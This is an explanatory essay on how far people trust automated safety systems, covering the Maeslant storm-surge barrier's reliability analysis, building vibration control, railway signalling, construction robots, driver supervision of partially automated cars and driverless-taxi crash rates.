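On 21 December 2023, Storm Pia brought the forecast for Rotterdam to the closing level for the first time since the barrier opened. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, give this account of the night:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 01:00 | BOS paged the team and planned to close at 20:10 |
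| About 03:00 | The whole team was in place on both banks |
| 12:10 | The port received a first warning |
| 16:30 | The port received the request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | The signals for ships turned red |
| 20:10 | The gates moved out |
| About 21:30 | Both gates rested on the riverbed |
| About 02:00 | The river behind the gates rose above the falling sea |
| About 04:00 | The gates were afloat again, and half an hour later they were back in their docks |
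| About 05:00 | Shipping resumed |

BOS carried out the whole closure at the time it had set 19 hours earlier, and the team did not need to intervene. The water at Rotterdam peaked at 2.44 metres, compared with a forecast of 3 metres with the barrier open.

DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands closes all five storm surge barriers* (2018) describes crowds and a government minister watching the barrier close in January 2018, for the first time since 2007. But Bakker and colleagues explain that every closure before Storm Pia was either a test or ordered by the operators. Storm Pia was the first time in 26 years that the automatic decision system ordered a real closure at its normal level.

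By the rule of three, Rijkswaterstaat would need about 300 closures without a failure to show that the barrier fails less than once in 100 attempts. At one closure a year, that would take 300 years, and the barrier's parts would change many times in that time.

### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10

Engineers therefore calculate the non-closure probability, the chance that the barrier fails to close when required. Both the requirement and the estimates have changed considerably:

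| Date | Non-closure probability | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| Design, around 1989 | At most 1 in 1,000 | Requirement |
| 2003 | About 1 in 10 | New estimate by the Dutch nuclear consultancy NRG |
| After a 2006 study | At most 1 in 100 | Relaxed requirement, now in Dutch law |
| Later regular assessments | Often worse than 1 in 100 | Estimates |

Mooyaart gives two main reasons why the barrier's estimated failure probability was a hundred times higher in 2003 than at design, and neither is that the barrier had deteriorated. The designers had used one failure probability for all the software together, whereas NRG estimated one for each task, and the estimate for a single task exceeded the designers' total. The designers had also assumed that a first-rate safety organisation would run the barrier, but Rijkswaterstaat had not set one up. Anyone who trusted the barrier because of the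 original figure was relying on those assumptions.

Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not meet the 1 in 1,000 requirement. It relaxed the requirement after a study found that doing so would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. To make closures reliable enough to meet the new limit, it introduced risk-based maintenance and made repairs by staff during a closure a formal part of the procedure. The designers had originally removed people from the closure, also to make it more reliable.

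The dikes matter because a flood requires two failures. Mooyaart, Bakker and colleagues (2023), in *Economic optimization of coastal flood defence systems*, express this as:

flood frequency = dike failure frequency × non-closure probability

The first term is how often the sea would overwhelm the dikes if the barrier stayed open. Suppose that is once in 100 years. A barrier that fails once in 100 requests to close reduces floods to one in 10,000 years, while one that fails once in ten reduces them only to one in 1,000 years.

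The formula treats the two failures as independent. Mooyaart and colleagues defend this by arguing that most causes of non-closure, such as a hidden electrical fault, are unrelated to how high the water rises. An exception is a forecast that is too low, which they consider insignificant. But the barrier has never closed in a storm as severe as the one its designers planned for, so nobody has tested the assumption in the conditions where it matters most.

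Failure to close is also the main remaining danger. Mooyaart attributes more than 70% of Rotterdam's calculated flood frequency to it. He also estimates that a sea-level rise of about 25 centimetres could economically justify a requirement ten times stricter.

### A small fault tree

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back through the failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen to cause an event, and an OR gate joins failures that can each cause it alone.

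A much simpler barrier, with invented probabilities, can serve as an example. It fails to close if no order arrives, if the drive cannot move the gate, or if the gate does not sink. Either of two computers can give the order, so the order fails only if both computers fail.

| Failure | Chance per closure |
|---|---|
| Computer 1 | 2% |
| Computer 2 | 2% |
| Drive | 0.3% |
| Sinking system | 0.2% |

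If the computers fail independently, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

The OR gate combines the three ways to fail. The simplest method is to calculate the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1:

1 − (0.9996 × 0.997 × 0.998) ≈ 0.0054, or about 1 in 185

The second computer seems to have made the order the most reliable part of the system. But both computers may run the same program, so the same error could stop them together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each computer's failures have a shared cause, the chance of losing both is:

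0.1 × 0.02 + (0.9 × 0.02)² ≈ 0.0023, or 0.23%

That is almost six times the earlier figure, and it raises the total to about 0.73%, or 1 in 137. If a trained team could give the order by hand in 60% of these cases, the total would fall to about 0.59%, or 1 in 169. The team can help only with failures that it notices in time to correct.

A real barrier has many more essential parts. A hundred parts that each fail once in 10,000 closures are enough to make the barrier fail about once in 100 closures, even though each part is very reliable on its own.

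The analysis of the Maeslant barrier contains more than 1,200 pages of fault trees. Waasdorp found that one motherboard recurred in many branches, about 20 layers down, and that the analysis gave some parts a failure probability of exactly zero. The most important path to failure involved the software for the dock doors. Analysts had estimated its reliability with an outdated method. Rating the software one reliability class higher, without changing the software itself, reduced the calculated failure probability by a fifth before accounting for human help.

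The analysts add human help afterwards, with a separate program, which makes it hard to see which failures would still matter after the team had helped. According to Mooyaart, Rijkswaterstaat's reliability experts say that the assessment omits important kinds of failure and isn't good enough to validate.

### Checking the control software

The control software is due for replacement, so Rijkswaterstaat wanted an exact description of what the new version must do. Beers and colleagues, who include Rijkswaterstaat staff, wrote one for BESW in a formal language, in which every statement has a single mathematical meaning. They then used model checking, in which a computer determines whether the described system could ever break a given rule. Their model has about 500 trillion states, far more than test closures could cover.

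The researchers checked 40 rules. One was that the process of opening a dock door finishes if and only if at least two switches indicate that the door is open. Thirty-six of the rules held immediately. Others held after the researchers corrected the model or the wording, including one that the barrier's experts had deliberately made false to test the method. The last rule described a function that Rijkswaterstaat had already dropped.

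Writing the model also exposed a fault in the existing design document. If some pumps broke down, the software could switch on more of the others than the electricity supply allowed. The document contains 15,000 lines of low-level code, and nobody had formally checked it.

A proof of this kind covers only what is in the model. Beers and colleagues used a limited set of water levels and left out some combinations of broken pumps and valves. They also assumed that BOS sends its commands in a sensible sequence, so it never commands a gate to move out while the dock door is shut. The design document does not rule out that command, and the proof does not cover what BESW would do if BOS sent it by mistake.

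The finished program also has to match the model. Beers and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers compared part of the BOS code with its formal specification and found discrepancies.

Formal checking is spreading to other Dutch waterworks. Groote and Volk (2025), in *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour*, described a lock complex with a flood barrier in fewer than 400 lines and showed that 53 requirements held. Outsiders can't repeat the formal checks on the Maeslant barrier, because Rijkswaterstaat keeps that model secret for national security. Although the rules are public, residents have to trust the agency's assurance that the design follows them.

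### What might the calculation have missed?

A fault tree can include only failures that somebody has thought of. Waasdorp listed 58 events that the barrier's analysis might have missed or underestimated, including a pandemic that keeps staff at home and maintenance that leaves a part broken. Such a maintenance error has happened before. Nobody tested a pump after maintenance, and it failed when it was needed to operate the barrier.

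Waasdorp then invited nine experts to say which events were missing and how much each would raise the non-closure probability. Four took part. On average, they thought a missing event would raise the probability by about 5% of its current value, for example from 1% to 1.05%. They worried most about how the barrier would behave in an extreme storm, which one expert thought might alone double the probability. Another gave negative numbers because they thought human decisions made the barrier safer.

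Combining all the events gave a non-closure probability of 31% to 34%, which Waasdorp warns readers not to take literally. The warning is justified because the formula counts the original 1% again for every event. The published results correspond to about 36 events, and 36 separate risks of 1% combine to about 30%, even if the experts had said that none of the events made any difference. Adding only the increases would give a little under 3%, which is probably still too high because several of the events overlap.

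A third approach is flawed because Waasdorp entered the experts' average answer in the fault tree as a 5% chance of failure, when they had meant a 5% increase in a much smaller chance.

Waasdorp also estimated the effect of training, using error rates from a handbook for nuclear power plants. If the current 1% applies to operators with ordinary training, the non-closure probability would be about 0.4% with highly trained operators and 9% with poorly trained ones. Waasdorp concludes that the neglected factors could raise the probability about tenfold or cut it by up to half. The tenfold rise depends on the training figures, and nobody measured how often the barrier's own operators make mistakes.

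The study is better evidence of experts' doubts than of the true probability. Four experts thought the official analysis was incomplete, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. No comparable study has shown whether residents know about these doubts or would trust the barrier less if they did.

### Buildings that resist their own movement

In an active structural control system, sensors measure a building's movement, a controller calculates a force to oppose it, and an actuator applies that force, often by pushing a heavy mass near the top. The first full-scale system went into an 11-storey building in Tokyo in 1989.

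Some systems that reduce a building's sway need electricity, which a storm may cut. New York's Citicorp Center has a damper near the top, a 400-ton concrete block that slides on a film of oil maintained by electric pumps. In 1978, the tower's structural engineer, William LeMessurier, discovered that its joints were weaker than he had intended. He estimated that a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would occur about once every 55 years if the damper worked, and about once every 16 years if it lost power.

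Welders strengthened the joints at night, and the public learned of the danger only in 1995, from Joe Morgenstern's article *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*. The people who worked in the tower in 1978 may have felt safe, but their confidence could not have reflected the tower's condition, because nobody had told them about it.

Delay is a subtler problem. Suppose a building sways regularly with period T, and the controller applies a force proportional to the building's velocity but in the opposite direction. If the force arrives late by a time τ, the average power it delivers to the building is:

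P = −½ g A² ω² cos(2πτ/T)

Here g is the strength of the control, A is the size of the sway and ω is 2π/T. When P is negative, the force removes energy and reduces the sway. At a delay of a quarter of a period, the cosine is zero and the force removes no energy. With a somewhat longer delay, P becomes positive and the controller increases the sway.

A delay of 0.15 seconds hardly matters for a slow sway that takes six seconds. But the same building also vibrates faster, and in a vibration with a period of 0.4 seconds, the delayed force would add energy at about 71% of the rate at which an immediate force would remove it. Engineers can compensate for a known delay, but a controller that becomes slower than they expected may strengthen the vibrations it was meant to reduce.

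This is a strong reason to prefer passive devices, such as a damper that works like a car's shock absorber. They need no sensors, computer or power, but engineers have to choose a single setting for all winds and earthquakes.

Semi-active devices are a compromise between passive and active ones. A controller adjusts how strongly a damper resists movement, for example by opening a valve. The damper's force always opposes the movement between its two ends, so it can only absorb energy, whatever command it receives. A bad command can make it less effective than a well-chosen passive damper, but can't make it drive the building into motion. If the power fails, it still works as a passive damper.

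In 1998, the construction company Kajima fitted eight semi-active hydraulic dampers in a five-storey office building in Shizuoka, Japan. Each damper can produce a resisting force equal to the weight of about 100 tonnes but needs only about 70 watts of electricity, so batteries can keep the system running if an earthquake cuts the mains supply. *Reliability of Applied Semiactive Structural Control System* (Kurata and Kobori, 2003) examined the reliability of the installed system, but did not measure how much the people who worked in the building trusted it.

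Semi-active dampers also limit the effect of a single failure. If each of eight dampers had a 1% chance of failing to respond to its controller during an earthquake, at least one would fail in about 8% of earthquakes. The building would then have seven adjustable dampers and one fixed one, which is a modest loss. By contrast, if one of the Maeslant barrier's two gates stayed in its dock, half the waterway would remain open. A fault in a shared controller could still affect all eight dampers at once, so common-cause failures matter in buildings too.

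### Signallers who work beside the automation

Railway signallers deal with automation throughout a shift, so researchers can compare what they do with what they say about trust. On busy British lines, a program called Automatic Route Setting chooses routes for trains according to the timetable. Signallers watch it and can set routes themselves. A separate safety system, the interlocking, prevents both the program and the signallers from setting conflicting routes. A poor choice by the program therefore usually causes a delay rather than a collision, so trusting the program partly means trusting it to keep trains on time.

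Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced signallers at four control centres for 90 minutes each. They sorted the signallers' activities into five categories and compared these with answers to a trust questionnaire. Some signallers intervened much more than others, even at very similar workstations, and these groups differed significantly on some dimensions of trust. The strongest dimension was how well signallers felt they understood the automation, ahead of reliability and competence, which usually matter most in laboratory experiments.

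When trains run late, the program may hold one at a junction to let another pass. A signaller who understands why can leave the program alone. Otherwise, the signaller must either wait to see what happens or take over. In Lee and See's terms, trust that rests on this understanding is based on process.

The result does not show that reliability is unimportant. In Muir and Moray's simulated milk plant, the experimenters deliberately made the pump fail, so its competence varied a great deal. Signallers who use the same program see much the same reliability, so reliability can't easily explain why some trust it more than others. If the program started sending trains to the wrong platforms every hour, reliability would probably matter a great deal.

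The direction of cause is also uncertain. Signallers who understand the program may come to trust it, or those who trust it may watch it for longer and so learn how it works. Signallers may also feel they understand the program without being able to predict it correctly. A study could test this by pausing a recording and asking them which route the program will choose next. Still, the participants were professionals doing their real jobs, so the study is more relevant to working life than most experiments with students and simulated factories.

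### Robots and excavators on building sites

Construction workers may work near machines that can crush them. Testing their trust beside a real machine is expensive and potentially dangerous, so researchers often use virtual reality.

In *Enhancing perceived safety in human–robot collaborative construction using immersive virtual environments* (2018), You, Kim and colleagues placed participants on a virtual construction site with a robot, where some shared the robot's work area and others had a separate one. Those with separate areas felt safer, which the researchers attributed partly to greater trust in the robot and a stronger sense of being on a team with it. Participants who felt safer were also more willing to work with the robot again.

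The robot was equally capable in both groups. Separation makes a collision less likely, so it was reasonable to feel safer. But a worker who then trusted the robot more might be less careful on a site without that separation. The participants also knew that a virtual robot could not injure them, so the experiment may be a more reliable guide to which arrangement people prefer than to how much they would trust a real robot.

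In *Impact of VR-Based Training on Human–Robot Interaction for Remote Operating Construction Robots*, Adami, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) trained 50 construction workers to operate a demolition robot, some in virtual reality and the others in person with a real machine. The workers who trained in virtual reality reported more trust in the robot, perhaps because they could practise without breaking anything. But practice without danger might also make a machine seem safer than it is. Because the workers controlled the robot remotely, their ratings may reflect trust in their own skill as much as trust in the machine.

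The evidence on autonomous excavators is so far better for performance than for trust. In *An autonomous excavator system for material loading tasks* (2021), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reported that a real excavator worked for more than 24 hours without human intervention, about as productively as an experienced operator. A site manager could reasonably use that result when deciding whether to buy one, but a worker who has to walk behind the excavator needs to know how reliably it detects a person and stops.

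## How far do drivers trust cars that they must still supervise?

A partially automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to notice its mistakes, sometimes within two or three seconds. Drivers have less protection than railway signallers. When a signaller overlooks an error by the route-setting program, the interlocking prevents a collision and the usual result is a delay. Drivers also find it harder to keep looking for mistakes as the car gets better and makes fewer of them.

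### Fewer failures, less attention

After many uneventful miles, drivers have less reason to watch the road, so they may watch it less and respond late, or not at all, when the car fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, long before ordinary cars could steer themselves.

How dangerous a car is depends on how many failures the driver misses, which is the number of failures multiplied by the share that go unnoticed. An improvement therefore doesn't always make a car more dangerous. These invented figures are for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year.

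| Car fails once every | Failures a year | Share the driver misses | Missed failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 120 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 miles | 12 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 miles | 1.2 | 30% | 0.36 |

The car that fails every 1,000 miles is the most dangerous, because its driver's attention has declined faster than the car's reliability has improved. The most reliable car is the safest, even though its driver misses nearly a third of its failures.

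Drivers also get less practice at driving, but the evidence that this harms their skills is thin. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes a 1958 experiment in which people learned to keep a model plane level and on target. After a break of one or two years, they did worse for the first 15 minutes than they had at the end of training. Other research suggests that people retain this kind of skill well and forget step-by-step procedures more easily. Most owners of partially automated cars still steer by hand on local streets, so they are unlikely to forget how, but they get much less practice at recognising when the automation has failed and taking over.

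### The first hour

In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla for about an hour near Delft and Rotterdam, partly by hand and partly with adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat asked how much they trusted the automation and how much they trusted the situation as a whole.

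These drivers stayed involved, overruling the lane centring 3.1 times a minute and keeping their feet on or above the pedals 65.8% of the time when adaptive cruise control was on. They rated their trust in the automation at about 75% of the scale and their trust in the situation at about 84%. Stapel and colleagues think trust in the situation was higher because the drivers were confident in themselves.

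The steering figure may overstate how often drivers deliberately rejected the car's choices, because it counts every moment when their steering differed from the software's. Drivers reported feeling at risk in only 2.9% of these moments, so most were probably routine. Foot position is also a doubtful sign of distrust, since drivers did not move their feet away from the pedals more when their trust rose.

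On quiet motorways, the automation cut the number of times drivers followed another car with a gap of less than 0.8 seconds from about 81 an hour to 11. Drivers might easily overlook this safety benefit because they rarely felt at risk when following that closely.

A short drive can also improve calibration. In *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018) questioned 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry before and after they tried two cars made by Tesla, Mercedes or Volvo. None of the employees had been in a partially automated car before. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the car to handle a situation without them taking over.

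| Situation | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane and distance on a motorway | 4.21 | 4.62 |
| Curve on a motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 |
| Deer crossing the road | 2.69 | 2.20 |

These changes mostly suit what the cars could do. All of them could keep their lane and distance in ordinary traffic, but they sometimes strayed on tight curves, and none could detect animals. The drivers' trust came to distinguish better between what the cars could and could not do, which Lee and See call greater resolution. But the drivers never encountered a deer, heavy rain or darkness during the test, so they cannot have learned about these from the car's mistakes. Much of the improvement may have come from an expert in the passenger seat who explained the system to them, which most buyers do not have.

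### A month later

Studies of longer use are less reassuring. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 people for a month. The researchers came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Ten people drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. By the end of the month, these ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Once used to Pilot Assist, they were about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with it on as when driving manually.

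Morando, Gershon and colleagues at MIT (2021) examined 290 occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. The drivers looked away from the road more before switching it off than afterwards, and they did not compensate with longer looks at the road.

The system probably accounts for part of the difference from the Delft study. The Corolla's lane centring cannot keep the car in its lane without the driver's help, and the car begins to swerve if it detects no hands on the wheel. De Winter and colleagues call it "shared control" when person and machine steer together, and "traded control" when one takes over from the other. They disagree about which is better for driving. One argues that shared control keeps drivers ready to catch errors, and another that it brings too little benefit. They agree that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings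 and traded control in simple ones. A motorway is usually simple, so it suits traded control until something unusual happens.

Duration also matters, because an hour gives drivers little time to form habits. But 18 of the 30 Delft drivers had used adaptive cruise control before, and they kept their feet near the pedals about as much as the others. Even these experienced users may have been more cautious than usual because an experimenter sat behind them and they had sensors attached to their bodies. The month-long study recorded drivers with cameras, without anyone watching from the back seat. It had only ten Volvo drivers, so its ratios are imprecise, but the small sample alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

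Drivers can stay attentive while supervising an automated car. De Winter and colleagues cite experiments in which automation made motivated drivers more aware of their surroundings, probably because they no longer had to steer. But it is hard for drivers to stay motivated when nothing goes wrong.

### Looking at the danger without responding

Even a driver who watches the road may respond too late. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. The researchers explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a bag in the lane, 21 drivers crashed even though they were looking at the object. The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the danger but did not understand that they needed to act.

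Crash records suggest that late responses also occur on public roads. A NHTSA investigation of Autopilot, closed in 2024, identified 467 relevant crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. These figures exclude cases where a driver took over successfully, so they don't measure how often supervision fails. There is evidence for each step by which uneventful driving leads to late responses, but it comes from different drivers and different cars.

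### A crash in San Antonio

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces these steps in detail in a crash on Interstate 10.

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling in the centre lane at almost 75 mph, where the limit was 70. Its driver was using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, which allows hands-free driving on certain motorways but requires drivers to watch the road. A Honda had stopped in the same lane, possibly because alcohol had impaired its driver. The car ahead of the Ford swerved around the Honda, but the Ford hit it without braking or steering away, and the Honda's driver died.

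The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, the car travelled about 167 metres while he looked back and forth between the central screen and the road. Each look at the screen lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds, and his three looks at the road totalled at most 0.4 seconds.

A camera on the steering column was monitoring his eyes, but the software rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning. It counted a driver as distracted only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds without triggering a warning.

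Two other systems in the car might have prevented the crash. Its adaptive cruise control could brake for stationary vehicles, but Ford had designed it not to do so above 65 mph, because at long range it might mistake a sign or bridge for a car and brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual did not mention this limit, so even a driver who had read it carefully could have trusted the cruise control too much. Automatic emergency braking was on but did not activate. Ford told investigators that it would not expect such systems to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence at that speed in the dark.

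The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that the driver was distracted and failed to respond, and it attributed his distraction to overreliance on the automation. It also blamed the Honda's position and the car's failure to detect the Honda. Nobody had measured the driver's trust, so the NTSB inferred overreliance from his behaviour. A few minutes before the crash, the car had twice prompted him to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within about two seconds each time, so an earlier warning might have made him look up.

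### What a name leads people to expect

Some drivers overestimate a system before they have used it, and its name may be one reason. Teoh (2020), of the IIHS, asked about 2,000 American drivers what they thought was safe with five partial automation systems, giving the systems' names but not their makers. For "Autopilot", 48% thought taking their hands off the wheel would be safe. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist". About 6% thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, roughly twice the figure for the others.

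That survey isolates the effect of the name well, but it measures what people believe rather than how they drive. In a 2020 experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 90 people learned about the same system under one of two invented names before driving with it. Of those told it was called "AutonoDrive", 42% said the name made them think the car could drive itself, compared with 17% for "DriveAssist". The AutonoDrive group also heard more about the system's abilities and less about its limits, so the name may not be the only reason they overestimated the system in other ways.

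Advertising can overstate what a car can do even more than the name of its driving system does. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

Regulators have started to act on such claims. In 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving". California's Department of Motor Vehicles threatened to suspend Tesla's sales over its marketing of Autopilot, but Tesla avoided the suspension by changing that marketing. Names may have less effect on owners who have driven the car for months, but they have other reasons to trust it too much.

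### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee had also been pressing the accelerator, and Tesla had instructed drivers not to use Autopilot on that kind of road. If drivers ignored warnings to pay attention, Autopilot switched itself off, but they could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. Marquette Law School reports that this "strikeout" had happened to McGee 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on the day of the crash. He had plenty of evidence that he was not watching closely enough, but he had probably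 also learned that a lapse usually caused only brief inconvenience.

Before the trial, the judge dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, July 2025). The jury therefore had to decide whether the car's design and warnings were defective, not whether the name "Autopilot" was unlawful. The judge still let jurors consider marketing when deciding whether to punish Tesla. Defence lawyers at WSHB think the marketing strongly influenced the award.

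In August 2025, the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (August 2025). McGee had settled separately.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, business groups supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored them with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The business groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019 and that the extra braking might have caused other crashes. They also warn that such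 verdicts will discourage companies from offering safety technology at all.

Much of this argument is about what was technically possible in 2019, but a longer lockout after repeated warnings would have needed no new sensor. One of the plaintiffs' experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called that claim speculative.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also supported Tesla. They asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

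### What regulators are doing

After the San Antonio crash and a similar one in Philadelphia, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that reduces inattention and misuse, and to require cars to record how their automation behaved. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, when its staff saw the driver's post in an online forum.

The NTSB also asked Ford to correct two problems with BlueCruise. The system had allowed a driver impaired by alcohol to travel at 72 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph, and the driver killed two people. It could also operate with emergency braking switched off.

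In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that drivers must still supervise. The agency had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights, and these included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In June 2026, it opened a special investigation after a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026), but this does not establish whether the system caused the crash.

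### Can a car keep its driver attentive?

Attention warnings change how drivers behave. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people new to Autopilot together drove about 12,000 miles with it in a month and received 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within a few seconds, and fewer warnings escalated over time.

However, the drivers also learned how the warnings worked. The longer they used Autopilot, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after a warning stopped, and the more they did other things around the time of a warning. The car detected hands by small forces on the steering wheel, so drivers learned to stop the warnings with a quick nudge, which they could do without watching the road.

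A camera measures attention more directly, but its usefulness depends on the rules the software applies. Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, tests whether cars respond to repeated short glances away from the road, such as glances that add up to ten seconds within any thirty-second period. The Ford driver in San Antonio looked away for at least 92% of the last five seconds. At that rate, a ten-second limit would have triggered a warning after about 11 seconds. The recording covers only five seconds, so we can't tell whether the warning would have come in time.

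Cameras can also classify drivers as attentive just because their eyes point toward the road. The NTSB found that Ford's system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held up in front of it. Most cameras would also have classified as attentive the test-track drivers who crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Sensors on the body do not yet solve this problem, because Stapel and colleagues could not reliably identify individual risky moments from heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance.

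Lockouts give drivers a stronger reason to pay attention, since those who ignore warnings lose a feature they like. McGee's 23 strikeouts suggest that a lockout has little effect if the driver can cancel it in seconds. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen its warnings and add longer suspensions for repeated misuse. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this was enough, citing 20 crashes in updated cars. It is impossible to tell from the number of crashes whether the recall helped without knowing how far the updated cars had driven.

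Stricter monitoring could also lead drivers to switch the automation off. They would then lose benefits such as the longer following distances in the Delft study, but they would have to watch the road again. Researchers therefore need to count how often drivers look away and also compare crashes among all owners of a car, including those who stop using the automation.

### When the car can talk

Carmakers are adding language-model assistants that can answer questions, suggest routes and explain what the car is doing. A driver who gets good advice from one for weeks might start to believe that the car drives equally well, even though different software may control the steering.

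*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) presents this as an idea to investigate, not an established effect. The paper mainly concerns Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away until the car signals them to take over. The same mistake could be more dangerous at Level 2, where drivers are supposed to watch all the time.

In the closest experiment, which is older, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) had 100 people use a driving simulator. Those whose automated car had a name, a gender and a human voice trusted it more than those whose car drove the same way without them. These features can therefore raise trust without any improvement in the driving, but the car did not hold conversations or demonstrate its reliability by giving good advice.

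| Idea | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A human voice and name increase trust in an automated car | Tested in a simulator |
| Conversation changes how sleepy drivers feel and how engaged they appear | Tested on a track |
| Conversation helps drivers take over safely | Not established |
| Good advice makes drivers overrate the car's driving | Proposed, not yet tested |

Feng also warns that a pleasant conversation after a driving error could restore people's trust before anyone has fixed the fault. To test whether trust spreads from advice to driving, Feng suggests varying the quality of each separately while keeping the presentation similar. For example, two groups could use cars that drive equally badly, but only one group would get good advice from the car's assistant. If that group watched the road less or took over later, the assistant would have made them overtrust the car.

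## What do passengers and the public think of cars with no driver?

Passengers in a driverless taxi don't need to pay attention to the driving, but they do have to decide beforehand whether the car is safe enough to ride in. Most Americans think it isn't, although the crash record suggests it is, at least for Waymo in the cities where it has driven most.

### The crash record

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by January 2025 with nobody at the wheel. The researchers counted Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, and calculated human crash rates from police records for the same types of vehicle and road in the same areas. Waymo's cars had significantly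 fewer crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the IIHS, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people don't report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported. This left 159 of the 736 crashes, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

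| City | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin rate is based on only two Waymo crashes. The combined figure could also be misleading if Waymo and human drivers split their miles differently between the cities. But at the human crash rate for each city, Waymo's cars would have had about 192 crashes instead of 64, so the reduction is still 67%.

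Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco may be partly due to how police record crashes. More than half of the recorded crashes involving human drivers there caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so San Francisco's police probably record fewer minor crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than human drivers', although Waymo had only about five such crashes.

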